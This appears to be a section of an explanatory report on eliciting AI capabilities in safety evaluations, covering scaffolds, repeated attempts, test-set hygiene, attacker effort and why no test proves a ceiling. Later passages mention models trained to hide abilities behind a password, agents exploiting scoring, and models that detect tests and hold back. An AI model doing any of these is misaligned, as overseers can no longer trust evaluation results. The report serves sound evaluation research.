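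More recent models seem to depend less on a specialised scaffold. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary score. METR had earlier tested the two products with a few other models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found no major improvements either. But both products are mostly for people who check the agent's work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents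 worked alone.

### What repeated attempts are worth

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the model's pass@10 on that task, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is about 40%.

The 40% is the relevant figure if the user can recognise success and failures have little consequence. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer meets both conditions, because they can check whether each attempt worked and nobody else sees the failures. With 59 attempts, their chance of success would reach 95%.

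If the person can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they have to pick one of the ten answers at random, and the chance that it is right is 5%, the same as with a single attempt.

Repeated attempts are also worth less when failure is costly. Suppose the target is a live system, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting someone who then locks the attacker out. The chance of getting to make another attempt is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 each time, so the chance of succeeding within ten attempts is

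0.05 × (1 − 0.76¹⁰) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.195.

This is about half the original figure, and even unlimited attempts would raise it only to 20.8%.

The 40% is also wrong if the 5% is an average over different tasks. A model that always completes five tasks out of 100 and never completes the others also averages 5%, but it would still score 5% with ten attempts at each task. Real results fall between this case and an equal chance of success on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, ten attempts would solve 99.9% of them. GPT-5, however, would probably still fail most of the tasks in the failed third if given extra attempts.

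Compounding also magnifies any error in the original estimate. If the 5% comes from one success in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The chance of success within ten attempts could then be anywhere from 1% to 94%. Evaluators who care about rare successes need many more attempts to estimate how often they occur.

### Choosing the setup on separate tasks

A safety tester who tries many prompts and tools on the test tasks can overfit to those tasks, just as a developer can overfit to a leaderboard. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) therefore recommends improving the agent on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. Evaluators handle a failure differently depending on its cause.

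| Failure | Example | What evaluators do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
| Trade-off | Careful checking uses up the token budget | Fix it as if it were spurious, or leave it after working on it in development |

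These rules are meant to raise the score. A developer usually wants a high score on a leaderboard, but may prefer a low one on a test that could delay a release. METR says that evaluators should not lower the total by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, and it treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming.

Scores can also be too high. METR advises evaluators to look for memorised solutions and to be suspicious if an agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks. It also suggests running several versions of an agent and using the one that shows the highest capabilities. If evaluators choose that version on the test tasks, selection bias will tend to inflate its score. In a safety test, an overestimate may be less harmful than an underestimate, but evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the version on the development tasks.

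METR had not run a full evaluation under these guidelines when it published them, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Its current practice is similar. It chooses a scaffold using a small development set, then runs every task in a larger test set six times independently. It checks that the model had enough tokens and did not earn credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred evaluators of agents to METR's protocol for further guidance.

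The published result also needs a description of the effort behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim without this information "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Besides the details any benchmark report should give, readers need to know the tools, the token budget and whether people intervened. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends human help with problems unrelated to the ability under test, such as infrastructure failures. This is practical when the evaluation has only a few tasks, but the score then reflects the model's performance with human help.

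Evaluators should label the highest attainable score as an upper estimate of what ordinary users will get and keep it out of rankings based on single attempts.

### How hard evaluators have to try

How much effort evaluators should put into raising a model's score depends on whose misuse they are testing for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases one threshold on what a model would enable people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to do. Another concerns a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A few days of work on prompts might be enough to imitate the first group, but would imitate the second poorly. UK AISI also considers how malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation.

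Developers can promise thorough elicitation without showing that it is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they justify their elicitation methods as a match for the efforts of likely attackers. One framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". It scored 50% on this criterion because it gave no evidence that these steps were enough and did not connect them to what attackers might do.

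Evaluations have sometimes left out even simple elicitation steps. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes Anthropic admitting that some of its past evaluations lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step, and takes little effort to try. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain above 9 on many benchmarks, though they got much lower estimates from a different group of models.

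### Can any test prove a ceiling?

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but no number of failures shows that it can't, so evaluators can never rule out a critic's claim that one more technique would have worked. If a model fails a task in all six of METR's runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and even then it would apply only to the setup that the evaluators used.

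Davidson and colleagues therefore advise treating a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound on what is possible, because future attackers may have better techniques than today's evaluators. The same score can still be an upper estimate for ordinary users. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

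A company can decide whether to release a model without knowing the most the model can do. It needs to know whether people with limited skill, money and time are likely to get the model past a dangerous threshold. To allow for capabilities its tests failed to elicit, it can add a safety margin and start protective measures below that threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. A 10% chance per independent attempt becomes 65% over ten attempts, so the low pass mark also allows for users who keep trying. The right size for the margin is still a matter of judgement.

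Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on a model whose abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out the ability by other means. A technique that fails this test is unreliable, but one that passes may still miss abilities that nobody deliberately put in the model. METR also suggests asking a second team to try to beat the first team's score, and checking later whether the model was more capable than predicted.

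Repeated attempts do not reveal a model's full capability if it recognises the test and holds back every time. Anthropic warned in its 2026 policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A test can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

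How much margin a developer needs also depends on what it can do after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company that monitors how people use its model could use a smaller margin, because it can restrict access when someone finds a dangerous enhancement. A company that lets people download the weights can't take them back, so its margin has to cover techniques that nobody has discovered yet.
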